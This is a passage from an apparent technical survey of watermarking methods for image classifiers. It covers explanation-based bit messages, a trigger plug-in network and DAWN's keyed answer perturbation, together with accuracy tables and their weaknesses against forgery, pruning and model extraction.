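To read a message of $k$ bits, the owner divides the trigger picture into $k$ parts and makes many versions of it with random parts blacked out. The owner sends these to the suspect and records the probability of the correct label for each one in a list, $v$. A table $M$ has one row per version, with a 1 for every visible part and a 0 for every hidden one. A form of linear regression then gives each part a weight:

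$$W = (M^{\top}M + \lambda I)^{-1}M^{\top}v.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the constant $\lambda$ keeps the result stable. A part with a positive weight counts as 1 and a part with a negative weight as 0. Suppose the trigger shows an eagle, which the network can label correctly every time. If the probability of "eagle" is usually higher when the top left corner is visible, that corner contributes a 1. If hiding the next part makes "eagle" slightly more likely, that part contributes a 0.

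During training, a penalty pushes each weight towards the sign the message requires, while the ordinary loss keeps the labels correct. Shao and colleagues embedded a message, a small picture of the letters "AI", in a ResNet-18 using several kinds of trigger picture. The table gives the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for the shortest and longest messages. The unmarked networks were 90.54% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 76.38% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

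| Trigger picture | CIFAR-10, 64 bits | CIFAR-10, 1,024 bits | ImageNet, 64 bits | ImageNet, 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract picture | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| Pure noise | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.58 | −0.98 |
| Unrelated picture | −0.05 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −1.12 |
| Stamped picture | −0.16 | −1.50 | −0.62 | −2.90 |
| Black border | −0.17 | −1.50 | −0.60 | −3.54 |

Long messages in pictures close to the genuine data did the most harm, even though the labels were correct. The network has to respond oddly to hundreds of blacked-out versions of an almost ordinary photograph, and this probably affects how it processes other photographs. A 64-bit message avoids most of the loss and is still strong evidence, with a p-value of about $10^{-13}$.

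Shao and colleagues compare their method with wrong-label triggers by measuring accuracy on test pictures and triggers together. With 1,024 triggers, the conventional watermarks score about ten points lower, nearly all because the 1,024 intentionally wrong answers are counted as errors alongside the results for 10,000 test pictures. On the test pictures alone, the results are mixed. The explanation watermark scored higher with unrelated pictures as triggers on CIFAR-10 (90.01% against 88.14%), but lower with a black border as the trigger on ImageNet (72.84% against 74.32%). Its clearer advantage is in avoiding misfires, because the model isn't taught a wrong label for the trigger that it could also give to a genuine input resembling it.

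In 36 tests on independent image classifiers, the lowest p-value was 0.012, just above the 0.01 threshold. With that many tests, chance alone would produce a value this low about a third of the time. Marked networks gave far smaller values, so a judge could easily set a stricter threshold. Protection against deliberate forgery is less certain. Shao and colleagues prove that a forger succeeds with probability $1/2^k$, but their proof assumes that the forger picks trigger pictures at random rather than calculating them to produce the desired message.

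The message stayed readable after pruning and after fine-tuning, which left more than 85% of its bits intact. When attackers embedded their own message, 90% of the owner's bits survived, but 82% of the attackers' bits were also readable, so the owner still needs a time-stamped commitment. All these attacks start from the owner's weights, so they don't show whether the message would survive model extraction.

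Reading the message takes many more queries than an ordinary trigger test. For a 256-bit message, Shao and colleagues tried between 64 and 1,024 partly blacked-out versions of a picture, and the method failed when they used too few. A suspect's server could easily detect hundreds of copies of one picture with black squares. The test works best with probabilities, although Shao and colleagues also describe a version that records only whether each label is correct.

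### A separate network for the triggers

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Free Fine-tuning*, leave the original weights untouched by putting the watermark in a small second network. This plug-in, a ResNet-18, learns to give preset labels to pictures with certain generated backgrounds. It also learns to put pictures with other backgrounds in an extra "no trigger" class. The program then adds its output to that of the original network. If $p_l$ is the original network's probability for label $l$ and $q_l$ is the plug-in's, the combined score is

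$$y_l = \begin{cases} p_l + \alpha q_l & \text{if } l \text{ is one of the preset labels,}\\ p_l & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and $\alpha$ sets the plug-in's influence. The "no trigger" output adds nothing to any score.

This formula limits the effect on genuine inputs. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the plug-in assigns a probability of 0.99 to a photograph containing no trigger. Its other outputs add up to 0.01, so they can change the label only if the original network's top two probabilities are within 0.01 of each other. Retraining a network with triggers gives no such limit for an individual picture.

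However, the plug-in doesn't remove wrong labels. If the background of a customer's photograph resembles a trigger, the plug-in may treat it as one and override a correct answer. Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds partly because they should survive resizing and other processing, but a trigger that tolerates more changes may also have more lookalikes. Training on other backgrounds should reduce this risk, much as cover images do in SEW.

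The method requires little training because the owner can train one plug-in and attach it to many models. Wang and colleagues tested it on six ImageNet networks and on commercial services, and report perfect ownership verification with almost no loss of function. But a thief who has the program can disconnect the plug-in, if they notice it, and keep an unmarked classifier. Extraction should usually remove the watermark too, since the plug-in barely affects the answers to ordinary queries.

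### Wrong answers to real customers

In *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) take the opposite approach and design the mark specifically for model extraction. A program in front of the service changes the answers to a small share of customers' queries, and the owner's network itself carries no watermark. Anyone who trains a copy on the answers also trains it on these wrong labels, and so unknowingly embeds the trigger set.

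For each picture, the program computes a 256-bit keyed hash. If the first 128 bits, read as a number, are below $r \times 2^{128}$, the program changes its answer, so $r$ is the share of queries affected. The other 128 bits determine how it shuffles the class probabilities. Someone without the key can't predict which pictures will get a wrong answer, but the same picture gets the same answer every time, whichever customer sends it. The owner registers the affected pictures for each customer, so a match also shows whose queries the thief used.

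The program can't tell honest customers from thieves, so both get wrong answers at the same rate. To keep the rate low, Szyller and colleagues first calculate how many triggers the ownership test needs, then divide by the number of queries a thief needs to make a useful copy:

$$r = \frac{\text{triggers needed}}{\text{queries needed for a copy}}.$$

They accept a copy that matches only half its triggers, and allow for the judge having to test a million customers' trigger sets. The rate stays below 0.5% in all six of their examples. The last column shows the effect on an honest customer who sends 10,000 different pictures.

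| Classifier | Triggers needed | Queries for a copy | Answers changed | Changed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 109 | 25,600 | 0.426% | 43 |
| Traffic signs, small network | 47 | 25,520 | 0.184% | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 109 | 160,000 | 0.068% | 7 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-34 | 47 | 100,000 | 0.047% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 109 | 100,000 | 0.109% | 11 |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 | 27 | 100,000 | 0.027% | 3 |

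The large CIFAR-10 network already makes about 530 mistakes in 10,000 pictures, so the ten or eleven more that DAWN would add would be hard to notice. The small MNIST network makes only about 90, and DAWN would add more than 40. DAWN's errors also differ from misfires because they do not depend on what a picture shows, so a clear stop sign is as likely to be affected as a blurred one.

Customers can't catch the error by sending the picture again. Szyller and colleagues also propose treating slightly altered versions of a picture the same way, so that a thief can't spot the changed answers by comparing near-copies. An honest customer who takes a second photograph to check a doubtful result may therefore get the same wrong answer. This is a nuisance in a photo-sorting service but could be dangerous in a medical or driving system.

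In tests of two extraction methods, copies matched between 71% and 100% of their triggers, above the required 50%. A thief with unlimited genuine pictures could still remove the mark while preserving accuracy, by fine-tuning the copy or extracting a second copy from it. The mark also doesn't protect against theft of the model file, because the file contains no trigger set.

The low rates depend on extraction requiring many queries. If a thief could copy the MNIST network with a tenth of the queries, the owner would have to change 4.3% of the answers to collect the same number of triggers. Splitting the queries among several accounts has a similar effect, because each account receives fewer triggers. Szyller and colleagues note that the Caltech-256 service could identify each of 35 colluding accounts and still keep the loss below 1%. The same protection for the small MNIST network would require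 changing about 15% of answers, so they recommend making fake accounts harder to create, for example by requiring a verified phone number or credit card.
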